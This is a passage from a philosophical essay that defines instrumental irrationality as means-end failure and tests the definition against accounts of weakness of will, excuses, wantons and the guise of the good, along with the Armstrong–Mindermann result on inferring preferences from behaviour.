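Followers of Hume can also accommodate such failures. Sinhababu, in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, starts from a problem: if people always do what maximises their expected desire-satisfaction, and if doing so is rational, nobody can act irrationally. He responds by distinguishing the standing strength of a desire from the force with which it moves us at a given moment. Vivid experiences can give a desire more force than its strength warrants. Anna's desire to race might be much stronger than her desire to rest, but the desire to rest may move her more because she can feel the warm sofa and can only imagine the pool. Sinhababu and Korsgaard disagree about what moves people to act, but both allow Anna to fail without having changed her mind about the race.

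### Irrationality or excuse

Suppose Anna's father died this morning. She still intends to race, perhaps because he was looking forward to it, and she knows she must register by five. She sits in front of the form and does nothing. It sounds cruel to call her irrational, and her grief already explains why she did nothing.

But explaining a failure does not show that there was no failure, and neither does excusing it. Korsgaard thought that we can usually say more about why a person's motivation was blocked than that she is irrational. Gardner, in *The Logic of Excuses and the Rationality of Emotions*, observes that the law sometimes excuses people because of fear (duress) or anger (provocation), and that outside the law grief and despair may also excuse. Since people need excuses only when there is something to excuse, we can say both that Anna's end and belief failed to lead her to act and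 that we should not hold it against her. The failure-based definition concerns only whether she failed. "Means-end failure" is often a kinder and more exact term than "irrational", which sounds like a reproach.

In some breakdowns, there is no failure to excuse. If Anna has a seizure at ten to five and wakes up in hospital at six, she could not have tried to register, so her case is like the power cut. Raz thinks that someone who has completely lost her rational capacities, as in advanced dementia, is no longer even a person. A definition that applies only to agents with a capacity to take means to ends does not apply to someone in that condition.

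Depression and compulsion can fall on either side of this distinction. Depression might remove Anna's intention to race, leaving her with no end to fail. It might make her falsely believe that she could register just as well next week. Or it might leave her end and beliefs intact but stop her from acting on them, and only in this case does it block motivation in Korsgaard's way. A compulsion to check the stove usually acts through Anna's motivation, since she keeps choosing to go back to the kitchen. If instead she tries to reach the laptop and her legs won't carry her, this does not make her instrumentally irrational under the definition, because she has tried.

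Tenenbaum hesitated to call Patty either rational or irrational if her phobia of the mathematics building took away her control. His caution is sensible when it is unclear whether someone could have tried. But if Patty was able to try, still had the end, and believed she had to enter the building to achieve it, then she committed a means-end failure, even if she had a good excuse.

### One capacity for ends and means

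*The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* notes that philosophers often list means-end coherence beside other requirements of rationality, such as intending what one judges one ought to do. Raz thinks it is a mistake to single out means-end coherence. In his view, we have a general capacity to appreciate and respond to reasons. When it malfunctions, we may fail to pursue available means to our ends, and this is all he means by "instrumental irrationality".

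Raz supports this view by considering what causes such failures. One teacher believes he ought to care how well he teaches, but does not care. Another does care, and believes that good teaching requires detailed comments on essays, but never writes any. Raz says that both are weak-willed and seem to fail by the same standards, although only the second neglects the means to an end he has. Similarly, chronic dithering can make people miss the chance to achieve an end they have, or stop them from adopting one they could easily see they should adopt. Raz concludes that there are no standards of rationality specific to means.

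David Sobel suggested that we could instead broaden the idea of instrumental rationality, so that people who fail to adopt ends they recommend to themselves would also be failing instrumentally. Raz replied that this merely stretches the term, and that it doesn't even fit ditherers, who can't recommend ends to themselves because they don't know their own minds.

Even if Raz is right about the causes, we can keep the failure-based definition. A weak knee may spoil both a woman's walk and her tennis serve, but it is still useful to say that she limps. Similarly, we can say that one teacher commits a means-end failure and the other doesn't, whatever their failings have in common. Raz's argument does threaten the idea that human beings have a separate instrumental faculty, which could work perfectly even when their judgement about ends had failed completely.

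His argument is also mainly about humans. He accepts that many animals have ends, try to achieve them, fail and try again, though they cannot adopt ends for reasons. He thinks the ability to reason about ends changes how the simpler abilities work in creatures that have both. If so, we should not expect humans to handle means just as clever animals do. But a definition meant to cover any agent must also cover animals.

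Raz locates the fault in the process, not its result. Even if Anna is better off for having missed the race, he would still say that she has shown an "executive defect". This fits the failure-based definition, which counts a lapse as a failure even when it turns out well. The encyclopedia records a worry about treating irrationality as only poor functioning. If we tell Anna that her attitudes clash, we seem to be asking her to change something, whereas a hearing test only tells a patient how well he hears.

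Raz accepts the comparison between reasoning and hearing. He says we can have reasons to listen but not reasons to hear, because we don't decide to hear, and that reasoning is much the same in this respect. A father who needs milk for his baby goes to the shop to get it, and it would be odd for him to go in order to avoid being irrational. That seems right about the father, who is functioning well, but it is less helpful to Anna, who has noticed that she isn't functioning well.

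### Malfunction compared with what?

Raz's idea could be built into the definition, so that a means-end failure is a malfunction in the process that carries ends into action. This would explain why power cuts do not count, and it would bring weakness, compulsion and depression under one heading. The definition would also have to say what the process does when it works, since something can malfunction only by some standard of working properly. Russell's main objection to Korsgaard is that she leaves a similar gap. She explains why motivation fails by citing things such as grief and illness, but when reasons succeed in moving someone, she says only that the person is rational. Russell compares this with explaining that an object did not catch light because it was damp, when we may also want to know how flames set things alight in the first place. His target is the claim that reason can move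 us without the help of desire, but his demand for an account of the successful case also applies to anyone who defines failure as malfunction.

Raz can say that the process works properly when it responds to reasons, which he thinks come from what is valuable. Nomy Arpaly's work shows how far this standard can depart from the failure-based definition. She points out that people sometimes neglect the means to an end because they unconsciously realise that they should not pursue that end. Suppose Anna keeps putting off the entry form for the race because she has an injured shoulder. Raz says that such a person may have abandoned her end without knowing it, in which case she is not irrational, or may be torn, in which case she is. But if Anna is torn, her reluctance is surely a good response to reasons. We can see this only by judging that she ought not to race, and the failure-based definition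 was supposed to avoid such judgements.

Evolution seems to offer a standard of malfunction that does not depend on anyone's values. A heart malfunctions when it stops pumping, because hearts exist today thanks to the pumping that ancestral hearts did. The process that turns ends into actions may have a function of the same kind, but natural selection favours whatever leaves descendants, which need not be what the agent wants. Millgram notes that in nineteenth-century England, outside special maternity hospitals, roughly 0.5 to 0.75 per cent of births killed the mother. For the larger families of earlier times, he puts a woman's overall risk at 3 to 5 per cent. A woman could have reasoned that she should abstain from sex because it might kill her and she didn't want to die, but we are descended from women who did not act on this argument.

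Many of those women committed no means-end failure, since they may have wanted children or sex enough to accept the risk. But if evolution gave us a mechanism that stops fear of distant dangers from controlling our behaviour, that mechanism would be working properly in a woman who firmly intended to avoid the danger and went ahead anyway. Rage may likewise be doing what it evolved to do when it makes Anna forget the registration deadline. In such cases there would be a means-end failure without a malfunction.

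A defender could reply that the evolved function is more general: to get a creature to take the means to whatever ends it has. This is rather optimistic about evolution. Millgram observes that evolution has had millions of years to perfect the machinery for simple movements such as lifting a cup, but no chance to solve newer and more elaborate problems by trial and error. More importantly, the reply presupposes the standard it was meant to supply, because to find out whether the mechanism has malfunctioned, we would have to ask whether the creature failed to take the means to its ends. Evolution would then explain where the mechanism came from, but not what counts as failure. Moreover, an exact copy of Anna that came into existence by chance would have no evolved functions, yet if it intended to race and ignored the form, it would be just as incoherent as she is.

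For things that people make, we can appeal to design. A smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire is broken because its makers intended it to sound. Anna has no maker, but other people have shaped her habits. Suppose that her coach wants to control which races his swimmers enter, and has trained them to leave all forms to him. Today he is away, and Anna knows that she must register herself, but she cannot bring herself to begin. The training is working exactly as he planned, and she still commits a means-end failure. Judging her by his design replaces her ends with his, and so brings in somebody's values after all, though not hers. (Machines, which really do have designers, raise the same difficulty.)

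Defining malfunction by the agent's own ends seems more promising, but it is circular. On this view, Anna's mental processes malfunction whenever they keep her from taking the means to what she is set on. This standard uses no outside values and gives the right result about the coach. However, it explains malfunction as whatever produces means-end failure, when the aim was to explain means-end failure as a kind of malfunction.

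One way to avoid the circularity is to judge a process by its effects over a lifetime. A process would then work properly if it generally helped the agent achieve her ends, even if it sometimes failed to. But the definition would no longer pick out the same failures. Anna's habit of ignoring paperwork might save her so much time that it helps her achieve her ends overall, even though it would make her miss the race she intends to swim this afternoon.

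Millgram raises a deeper doubt about all appeals to function. *Practical Nihilism* defends the view that there is no such thing as practical rationality, but parts of its argument describe what our cognitive equipment is for. In a note, Millgram concedes that we can understand and justify such descriptions only because we have some grasp of means-end reasoning. This seems plausible, because if we say that memory is for keeping plans available until we need them, we are describing memory as a means to something. We may therefore be unable to explain means-end rationality from scratch in terms of functions, because we need to understand means and ends before we can talk about functions.

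This dependence is not always a problem. We may need means-end reasoning to understand what a heart does, but that does not make the heart rational. A biologist can also define the heart's function by its history, without mentioning rationality. The risk is greater in psychology. If people reason about means as badly as Millgram thinks, their theories about what each part of the mind is for deserve some suspicion, as does any verdict about Anna based on them.

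The failure-based definition never mentions functions, so it does not need to rest on claims about them. "Malfunction" can then name one family of causes of means-end failure. A doctor treating Anna would want to know whether grief, illness or compulsion kept her from the form, but we can establish that she failed without knowing which.

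## Telling a failure from a different end

So far, Anna has failed because she still intended to race. An observer who saw only her afternoon on the sofa could doubt that she did. Perhaps she gave up the race at lunch, or never meant to swim at all, in which case she had no end to fail. This doubt becomes an argument against the failure-based definition once we add a claim about what it is to have an end:

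1. To have an end is to be disposed to take the means that one believes necessary for it.
2. So an agent that does not take those means does not have the end.
3. An agent commits a means-end failure only if it has an end and does not take such means.
4. So no agent ever commits a means-end failure.
5. A standard that nobody can violate cannot guide anybody.
6. So the standard of avoiding means-end failure guides nobody.

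Step 4 is already a problem for the definition, even if a theorist only wants to classify agents, not guide them. The definition can allow for one unusual agent that cannot fail, but if no possible agent can fail, then every agent is perfectly instrumentally rational, including Ben, who rarely gets round to taking the means to his ends.

Step 2 does not follow from step 1 on an ordinary understanding of dispositions. A fragile glass is disposed to break when someone drops it, but it may survive a fall onto carpet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the suggestion that instrumental rationality, "or some tendency toward it", is part of what makes something an intention, and a tendency can have exceptions. The argument needs the stricter claim that an agent never has an end if it neglects a means it believes necessary for that end.

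### Korsgaard's argument from guidance

Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argued in the opposite direction. She assumed that the instrumental principle guides us, and objected that empiricists in Hume's tradition cannot explain how. If a person's end is whatever her strongest desire moves her to pursue, Anna conforms to the principle whether she registers or stays on the sofa, so the principle cannot help her decide what to do. If the principle does guide us, willing an end must be more than being moved by a desire.

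Korsgaard's example is a woman who is determined to overcome her fear of roller coasters, but who walks away in terror when the moment comes. On Korsgaard's reading, the woman still wills the end and her terror defeats her. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard added that willing an end involves a commitment that extends to later occasions, including those on which one is tempted to give up. Someone who always lets "difficulty or dread or dullness" derail her never really wills anything. (The 1997 paper also argues that we need not take the means to our ends unless some ends are themselves required, but that concerns the authority of the principle and not whether anyone can violate it.)

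Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, agrees that we can recognise a choice as the agent's own only if she could fail to follow through on it. But neither he nor Korsgaard can establish this with the example of the woman at the roller coaster, because someone may object that she changed her mind.

### Finlay's sceptical answer

In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay (2009) accepts that nobody ever violates the instrumental norm. He sets two tests for any supposed command of reason. People must be able to violate it, and it must be so evidently reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it. He argues that every version of the instrumental norm fails one test or the other.

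A version about desires fails the second. Finlay imagines valuing world peace while believing that the only means to it is slaughtering half the world's population. It would be unreasonable to demand that he either start killing or stop valuing peace. A version about intentions, close to means-end coherence on its wide-scope reading, does better. Finlay thinks this version is what people have in mind when they talk about instrumental rationality, but he also thinks it is impossible to violate.

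His argument involves a kitten in a dark room. Finlay intends to spot the kitten so that he will not step on it, and believes he must turn on the light to do so. He knows that turning on the light will also startle the fish, but he does not intend to startle the fish. So intending to do one thing does not generally mean intending whatever else one will do in the process, and we need a reason to think that intending to spot the kitten means intending to turn on the light.

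Finlay's explanation is that an intention directs a person's deliberation towards a target. As long as someone believes he can spot the kitten only by turning on the light, deliberation directed at spotting the kitten must also be directed at turning on the light. For Finlay, intending to turn on the light consists in nothing more than this. He adds that intending to do something right now is already trying to do it. On this view, an agent who isn't trying to take a means she believes she must take now no longer intends the end.

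Finlay then redescribes the standard examples. A smoker who has resolved to quit has another cigarette, but he can still quit tomorrow, so abstaining today was not a necessary means. If the smoker has resolved never to smoke again, starting now, Finlay cannot imagine him lighting up while still intending to abstain. The smoker may have adopted a new end ("this will be the last, I swear"), given up in disgust, or told himself that his resolution has not taken effect yet. The woman at the roller coaster no longer intends to ride it as she turns away. Rage and grief make people abandon their ends for a while or lose sight of what they know, and the second is a fault in their beliefs.

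Finlay can still explain why we call such people irrational. A football player who loses his temper and commits a foul that makes his team lose has acted on a passing urge instead of a stable desire. Finlay thinks "irrational" ordinarily means roughly this, without reference to any command of reason.

Each of Finlay's redescriptions is plausible on its own, but they become strained when an agent pursues an end in some ways while neglecting it in others. Suppose that at 4:55 Anna is on the sofa, rinsing her goggles in a bowl, and knows that she must register by 5:00. She has just turned down a late dinner because of the early start. At 5:05 the club extends the deadline by an hour, and she jumps up and registers. On Finlay's view, she had stopped intending to race by 4:55 and started again ten minutes later, without noticing either change. He could say that she merely wished to race in the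 meantime, but people do not usually turn down dinner for a mere wish. He could also say that she was keeping her options open, or had briefly lost sight of the deadline. Either might be true in some cases like this, but he needs one of these explanations to be true in all of them.

He admits that his argument may go wrong by treating people as if they existed only from moment to moment. We can intend something without having it in mind, and passion can make us overlook such an intention, so that we neglect a means we believe necessary. He replies that the fault may lie in our memory or beliefs, or that we may not really intend an end while we are overlooking it. He also observes that the usual examples of instrumental irrationality, such as the smoker, don't involve an overlooked intention.

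That last observation matters more to philosophers who want to defend those examples than to the failure-based definition, which requires only that some agent could fail in some way, even by forgetting. The question is therefore whether someone can keep an end while overlooking it or neglecting a means to it.

### The marks of having an end

Raz thinks that a person can have an end and still fail to pursue the means to it. In a passage that Finlay quotes and rejects, Raz grants that pursuing the means is part of what makes something one's end, and suggests that this has misled people into thinking that such failure is impossible. On Raz's view, neglecting the means shows that a person lacks the end only if she also lacks feelings such as conflict, guilt and remorse.

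This suggests that having an end has several signs, and that a person can lack one of them and still have the end, as a child can have measles without a cough. One sign is taking the means, and another is planning. Wallace, following Michael Bratman, treats a choice as a commitment to a plan, which may be sketchy or detailed. People with a plan tend to fit their other choices around it. They also notice things that bear on it, return to it after an interruption, and regret its failure when their own neglect caused it. Anna showed most of these signs on the sofa.

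Raz's example of means-end irrationality shows how the marks help. A car buyer says that she has resolved to buy a certain car and knows that she must make an offer, but that she has no intention of ever making one. If we knew only what she says, we might reasonably suspect that she had not resolved to buy the car at all. But suppose that she has also sold her old car and insured the new one from Monday, and that she complains every evening that it is not yet in her garage. Then it makes more sense to say that she is set on buying the car and is failing to do what buying it requires.

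Finlay objects that people can feel conflict, guilt and remorse about things they merely desire or think they ought to have willed. He is right, and Raz's own distinction between desires and ends supports him. Raz points out that people may want something without having it as an end because they want to get it without trying, think they have no chance, or are too lazy to pursue it. A lazy man who would like to be fit may feel guilty every day. Regret alone is therefore weak evidence that someone has an end. Planning is better evidence, and a combination of marks is better still, because a mere desire would not normally produce all of them.

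The account is vague about how many marks are enough for someone to have an end. A smoker who throws away his ashtrays every morning and buys new ones every night may be a borderline case of having the end of quitting, and if so, it is also unclear whether he commits a means-end failure. The account also limits how thoroughly an agent can fail. Several of the marks, such as rinsing goggles or turning down dinner, are themselves ways of pursuing the end. If someone took no means to an end, never planned for it, never thought about it and never minded missing it, there would be no basis for saying she had it. Ben can have ends even if he hardly ever takes the means to them, but only if he shows the other marks. Korsgaard's remark about the person whom dread and dullness always derail is consistent with this limit.

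### Two ends, one choice

The same problem arises in computer science, where researchers have tried to build systems that infer what people want from what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's preferences if the person may be irrational.

They describe a person using two components. A *reward function*, R, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, and represents what the person wants. A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and represents all of the person's rationality, biases and lapses. The resulting behaviour is a *policy*, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the policy if

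p(R) = π

Suppose there is only one situation, with two options, staying on the sofa (A) and registering (B). One reward function gives A a value of 1 and B a value of −1, and another reverses these values. The table lists what three planners would choose.

| Planner | Reward favours A | Reward favours B |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the higher reward | A | B |
| Picks the option with the lower reward | B | A |
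| Picks A whatever the rewards | A | A |

If Anna chooses A, we can rule out only two of the six combinations. She may be a rational agent who wants to rest, an agent who wants to race and always errs, or an agent whose wants make no difference to what she does. She wants to rest in two of the four remaining combinations and to race in the other two.

In general, for every policy and every reward function, some planner connects the two. The planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy is enough to prove this. Watching for longer does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Asking Anna what she wants does not solve the problem either, because her answer is more behaviour, and we would have to assume that her planner makes her report her wants correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann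 also point out that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

In the two-option case, a helper who gives Anna A when she wants B leaves her with −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2, the worst possible. If the helper tosses a coin, the expected loss is 1, whichever option Anna wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem to the same effect, that whatever a helper does, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

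### Why simplicity does not decide

We can't dismiss the Anna who always errs on grounds of simplicity, which is how scientists usually choose between theories that fit the same data. In the table, "picks the higher" is no simpler than "picks the lower", and wanting A is no simpler than wanting B.

Armstrong and Mindermann extend this point to realistic agents. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For any planner p, they define a reversed planner, −p, which treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite. Reversing both components leaves the behaviour unchanged:

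−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

A program for the reversed pair needs only two extra instructions, so the two pairs are about equally complex. Which pair has the longer program depends on the programming language, and it would be odd if Anna's ends depended on whether a language made it easier to write "highest" or "lowest". So a small difference in length seems a poor reason to favor one pair, even though the usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves a theory's probability for each extra bit of program.

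Some absurd pairs do especially well by this measure. One combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with a planner that produces the observed behaviour. Another assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and treats her as a perfect maximiser of this reward. Both are easy to construct from the behaviour, so neither is much more complex than the behaviour itself. The second implies that nobody ever makes a mistake, much like the theory of ends that Korsgaard attacked. Excluding these pairs by hand would not solve the problem, because using one absurd pair in some situations and another in the rest creates a new absurd pair.

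Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible description of a person's wants and errors is more complex than the absurd ones. This is less secure than the result about reversed pairs, which does not depend on it. Showing that the sensible description is complicated is not enough, because human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that generates it might use real wants and a real, flawed planner. They can reply that the sensible description contains extra information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A record of behaviour includes those prices, but a sensible description would also have to specify how much of each price was a mistake. Unless there is a short recipe for working this out from the behaviour, the description must be longer. Nobody has found such a recipe, although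 one may exist.

### Looking inside the agent

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how an agent reaches its choice. Alice is playing poker against Bob and must call or fold. She holds a very strong hand that only an unlikely pair of tens could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and have calculated from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and have inferred from his manner that he is probably ahead. Either way, she makes the same choice and acts rationally on her beliefs.

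If Alice runs on a program, we can read it to find out what she wants. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above a half, she wants the money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is *below* a half, she wants Bob.

The example also shows that we have to identify an agent's beliefs and ends together, and the failure-based definition depends on both. Reading the program helps only if a variable labelled as the chance of winning actually represents that chance. A human brain has no labels, so we would have to work out what each part represents before we could tell what Alice wanted.

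### Fixing ends without values

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and cannot learn these from behaviour alone. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

The marks of having an end can play this role if they are part of what it is to have an end, but not if they are merely further data. On the first view, if an agent plans for A, takes the means to A and minds when it misses A, then A is its end, and a description on which it secretly wants B and always errs is wrong. On the second, adding Anna's goggles and regret to the record of her behaviour only gives us a longer record, to which the theorem still applies, and a sufficiently perverse planner will still explain it.

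A person's pursuits can differ from what she really values, so someone might object that this changes the subject. The difference is a serious problem for a machine that is supposed to serve her values, but the failure-based definition only requires us to know what she was pursuing. When Anna swims out of habit and misses seeing her sister, we need to know that she was set on racing, not what would have mattered most to her.

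An agent's values are not a reliable way to identify its ends. According to Finlay, Jean Hampton held that to will an end is to be committed to it because one judges it best, and that an instrumentally irrational person fails to will the end she acknowledges to be best. On that view, we could find out what Anna's end should be by asking what she judges best, without checking whether she registered. But this doesn't fit the version of Anna who thinks racing silly and swims only because her club is short of a swimmer. Nor does it fit the people Wallace describes, who find ingenious ways to put off worthy tasks and regard what they do instead as dubious. Wallace argues that choosing cannot consist in judging an option good, because people could then never choose against their better judgement.

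The definition can therefore leave out the agent's values only if it establishes the agent's ends another way, such as from the marks or the agent's inner workings. The evidence must also include more than how the agent treated the means in question, so anyone testing a language model for means-end failure will need evidence beyond the step the model left out.

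## Ends the agent has never evaluated

Anna can be set on swimming a race out of habit, without ever having asked herself whether it is worth her morning. She may still plan for it and mind missing it, and she can show these signs of having an end without judging its worth. But many philosophers think a person can have an end only if she sees some good in it. If they are right, an agent that evaluates nothing has no ends and so cannot fail to pursue them, and the failure-based definition applies to far fewer agents than it seems to.

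An agent can relate to a possible end in at least four ways. She is *moved towards* it when something in her pushes her to get it, as when Anna's hand goes to the biscuit tin while the race website loads. She *intends* it when she has settled on it. She *values* it when she thinks it worthwhile. She *endorses* it on reflection when she has considered her motive for pursuing it and wants that motive to guide her. Anna might be drawn to the biscuits without intending to eat any, or value learning Greek without intending to learn it. She might think winning worthwhile but wish she were less competitive. An end is unevaluated if she pursues it without having valued or endorsed it.

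### The wanton

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt described agents who never endorse or reject their own motives. People often care which of their desires moves them to act. A man who is tempted to daydream, for example, may want to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. Frankfurt called such a preference a second-order volition, and he called an agent with none a *wanton*. His wantons include all non-human animals that have desires, all very young children and perhaps some adults.

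Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict also wants to abstain, wants that desire to win, and struggles desperately against the craving. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires, but it never occurs to him to prefer that one of them win. He can still reason, and may deliberate about how to get the drug if it is hard to obtain.

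Suppose the wanton addict intends to buy the drug tonight and believes he must phone his dealer by six. At six he still intends to buy, but he is watching television and lets the time pass. Under the failure-based definition, this is a means-end failure. That seems right, since Frankfurt allows that a wanton may have excellent powers of reasoning, and we are judging only how this one used them. He may also be miserable all night without the drug, because a wanton can mind very much when he doesn't get what he wants, even if he doesn't care which of his desires wins.

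A wanton who always followed his strongest current urge could not fail in this way. Once the television attracted him more than the drug did, he would no longer be set on buying the drug. Wantons can fail in this way only if some of their plans persist when their urges change. Frankfurt's adult wantons seem capable of this, because he says that deliberation can delay their actions, but it would be rash to assume the same of every animal and infant.

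The unwilling addict shows why the definition should not treat every desire as an end. Suppose he has prepared a dose but then manages, for once, to resist and throws away the only syringe. He still craves the drug and knows that he needed the syringe to take it. If craving the drug were enough to make taking it his end, resisting the craving would be a means-end failure. But he gives up the intention to take the drug when he throws away the syringe, so he has not failed.

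Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it faded. In Frankfurt's view, this endorsement makes the desire his own and can make him responsible for acting on it. But he still has to phone the dealer by six to get the drug, just as the wanton does, and if he intends to buy and doesn't phone, he goes wrong in the same way.

### Wanting without valuing

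Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), distinguished between what moves a person and what she thinks is good. He identified a person's values with the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as defining a good and defensible life. Her *valuational system* is the set of considerations that, together with her beliefs, yields her all-things-considered judgements about what to do. Her *motivational system* is the set of considerations that move her to act. The two systems can differ, but they must overlap a good deal, because we would doubt that she valued something if it never inclined her to act.

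One of Watson's examples is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no value at all in injuring the man, so he has not weighed a small benefit against larger costs. Other desires of this kind last for years. Someone brought up to think that divorce is always wrong may remain averse to it even though he sees no justification for continuing his marriage.

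The definition gives sensible results about both men. The squash player has an urge but has not settled on acting on it, so he does not fail at anything by resisting it. The married man is different if his aversion has led him to settle on staying married. Suppose he has turned down a flat and told his family that he is staying, and he believes that his wife will leave unless he books a counselling session by Friday. If he never books it, he may be better off, even by his own standards, but he has failed at something he was trying to do. Watson's account allows this description, because he holds that people can act intentionally, though not freely, on motives that their values do not support.

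Watson also noticed that "what one most wants" can mean either what one desires most strongly or what one values most. The difference matters for the stronger standards of instrumental rationality, such as maximising expected utility, which requires a number for each outcome. The married man's numbers will depend on whether they measure the strength of his aversion or his opinion of his marriage, so a theorist who applies that standard must choose between the two. The minimal definition, which counts only means that the agent thinks necessary, requires no numbers.

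One could amend the definition to count only ends the agent endorses. Watson's criticism of Frankfurt suggests that this would not help much. A second-order volition is itself only a desire, and an agent could be a wanton about her second-order volitions, not caring which of them prevails. A third-order desire would just be another competing desire. Frankfurt had already argued that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, no further question about higher orders remains. Watson thought this arbitrary if it just means refusing to go any higher. So if endorsement consists in higher-order desire, the condition either starts a regress or stops at a desire the agent has not endorsed, and it is hard to see why an unendorsed desire should be acceptable at the second level but not at the first.

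The regress does not arise if we require *valuing* instead. Watson pointed out that people usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they would like to act on. A judgement that racing is worthwhile is about racing, and it does not need a higher-order judgement.

### Radios and mud

In "Putting Rationality in its Place", Warren Quinn imagined being in an odd state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He does not want to hear music, the news or anything else, and he sees nothing good in the radios' being on. Quinn thought that this state would give him no reason to turn the radios on, and he concluded that a disposition to act cannot by itself make an action reasonable.

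Quinn was arguing about reasons, so a defender of the failure-based definition can agree with him. The definition does not imply that the radio man has any reason to turn on radios. To apply it, we need only decide whether he *has an end*, and Quinn's brief description fits two different people. One man reaches for any silent radio he passes and forgets it once it is out of sight. He is drawn to radios much as a moth is drawn to a lamp, and if he never thinks to plug one in, he has not neglected the means to anything. Another man carries spare batteries, plans his walk home past the electrical shop, and is cross when it closes early. If he is set on turning on his neighbour's portable radio this evening, knows that it needs batteries, and carelessly leaves his batteries on the table, he has failed in the same way as Anna, even though his project is pointless.

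Some philosophers deny that Quinn's radio man has a desire. On their view, desiring something involves being disposed to feel pleasure at the thought of getting it, or to feel attracted to it, and he has no such feelings. If he had them, it would be less obvious that he has no reason to turn on the radios. This is a useful reply to Quinn, but the definition can remain neutral about it, because people often carry out intentions without pleasure, as when they file a tax return.

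In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. Asked what for, he says he just wants it, not for anything. Anscombe thinks that a listener who took him seriously would try to find out what was desirable about it. The mud might be a symbol of something or delightful in some way, or he might like to have something to call his own. Any of these answers would let us understand him. But if he insists that anything can be an object of desire and that he merely happens to want this, Anscombe calls what he says "fair nonsense".

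Anscombe allowed that people can want things that are not morally good or best. She thought that even Satan's resolution in *Paradise Lost* to make evil his good could make sense if he saw some good in it, such as keeping his will free from submission. In an essay on her book, Millgram reports that she argued that an intelligible action must have a point as well as a purpose.

The failure-based definition requires an agent to have a purpose, even if that purpose has no point. Suppose the man who wants mud has washed a saucer, bought a trowel and looked up the tides. He believes he must reach the river before dark, but he dawdles until nightfall. We have no idea why he wants mud, yet we can see what he was trying to do and how he failed. If he had only said that he wanted mud, we could reasonably doubt that he was set on getting it, but only because we would lack other evidence. Much the same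 would be true if he had only said that he wanted a new coat.

A better argument for requiring a point is that without one we often cannot tell what the means are. If the man wants mud for his complexion, clay from a chemist might do. If he wants a souvenir of the river, only mud from that river will do, and the saucer hardly matters. If he wants mud for no reason, it is unclear whether dried mud or a soup bowl would satisfy him. What most people see in an end determines which substitutes they would accept, and this affects which means they believe necessary.

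This shows that evaluation is useful, but not that it is necessary. The mud man may have firm dispositions to accept some things and reject others. If he throws out the dried mud, keeps the wet mud, and does not care about the crockery, his end is reasonably definite even though he can't say what is good about it. If he has no such dispositions, his end is vague, and it will often be unclear how the definition applies to him.

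### The appearance of good

Anscombe's example belongs to a long tradition of thinking that we desire things only under the appearance of good, an idea found in an old Latin maxim. Philosophers now call this view the guise of the good. If it is true of everything we pursue, the wanton and the radio man either see some good in their ends or have no ends.

The maxim can be a claim about judgement or about how things seem. As a claim about judgement, it conflicts with many ordinary cases. The married man has concluded that staying married isn't worthwhile, but he keeps trying to stay married. The claim also implies that a cat stalking a mouse has no end unless the cat can judge that catching mice is good, but even Raz accepts that many animals have ends.

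The claim about how things seem is easier to believe. T. M. Scanlon holds that part of having a desire is that there seems to be a reason for something. This can seem so even to someone who knows better, just as a straight stick in water still looks bent to people who know it is straight. On this view, staying married might still seem right to the man after he has decided that it is wrong. Watson would object that people can desire something that does not seem good to them at all, and that the squash player does not see even a little value in a broken nose. A defender could answer that hitting his opponent does look good to the player for a second, if only as revenge, and this disagreement is hard to settle.

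The failure-based definition does not depend on whether the maxim is true. Suppose that anything we pursue must seem good to us in some way. The radio man with the batteries is pursuing something, so we should conclude that lit-up radios seem good to him, even if he can't say what he sees in them. He then has an end under both the maxim and the definition. But an end can seem good to an agent without her ever having *judged* it good. The maxim would therefore exclude unevaluated ends only if it required judgement, and that is its least plausible version.

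Watson gives another reason to doubt that pursuit must begin with evaluation. Many activities have value for us only because we already have an appetite for them. Ending a fine meal by inhaling smoke looks incomprehensible to someone who has never craved tobacco. Smokers may value the cigarette after dinner, but they value it because they already want it, so wanting it can hardly consist in judging that smoking is worthwhile.

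### Acting for the sake of a value

In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, K. L. Sylvan goes further than the defenders of the guise of the good and argues for replacing ends with *values*, and "in order to" with "for the sake of". On this picture, a person holds ultimate values, such as equality and liberty. She forms intentions for their sake, such as to treat others as democratic equals, and then intends the smaller steps this involves. Each step has meaning for her because it is connected to something she holds dear.

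Sylvan begins by observing that many so-called means are not means. When someone builds a toy house for fun, laying a block is part of building the house, not a means to it, and buying the blocks is a precondition. On this strict usage, Anna's registration is not a means to racing. This is not a problem for the failure-based definition, in which "means" includes parts and preconditions. If Anna neglects a precondition that she thinks necessary, her attitudes clash whether or not we call the precondition a means.

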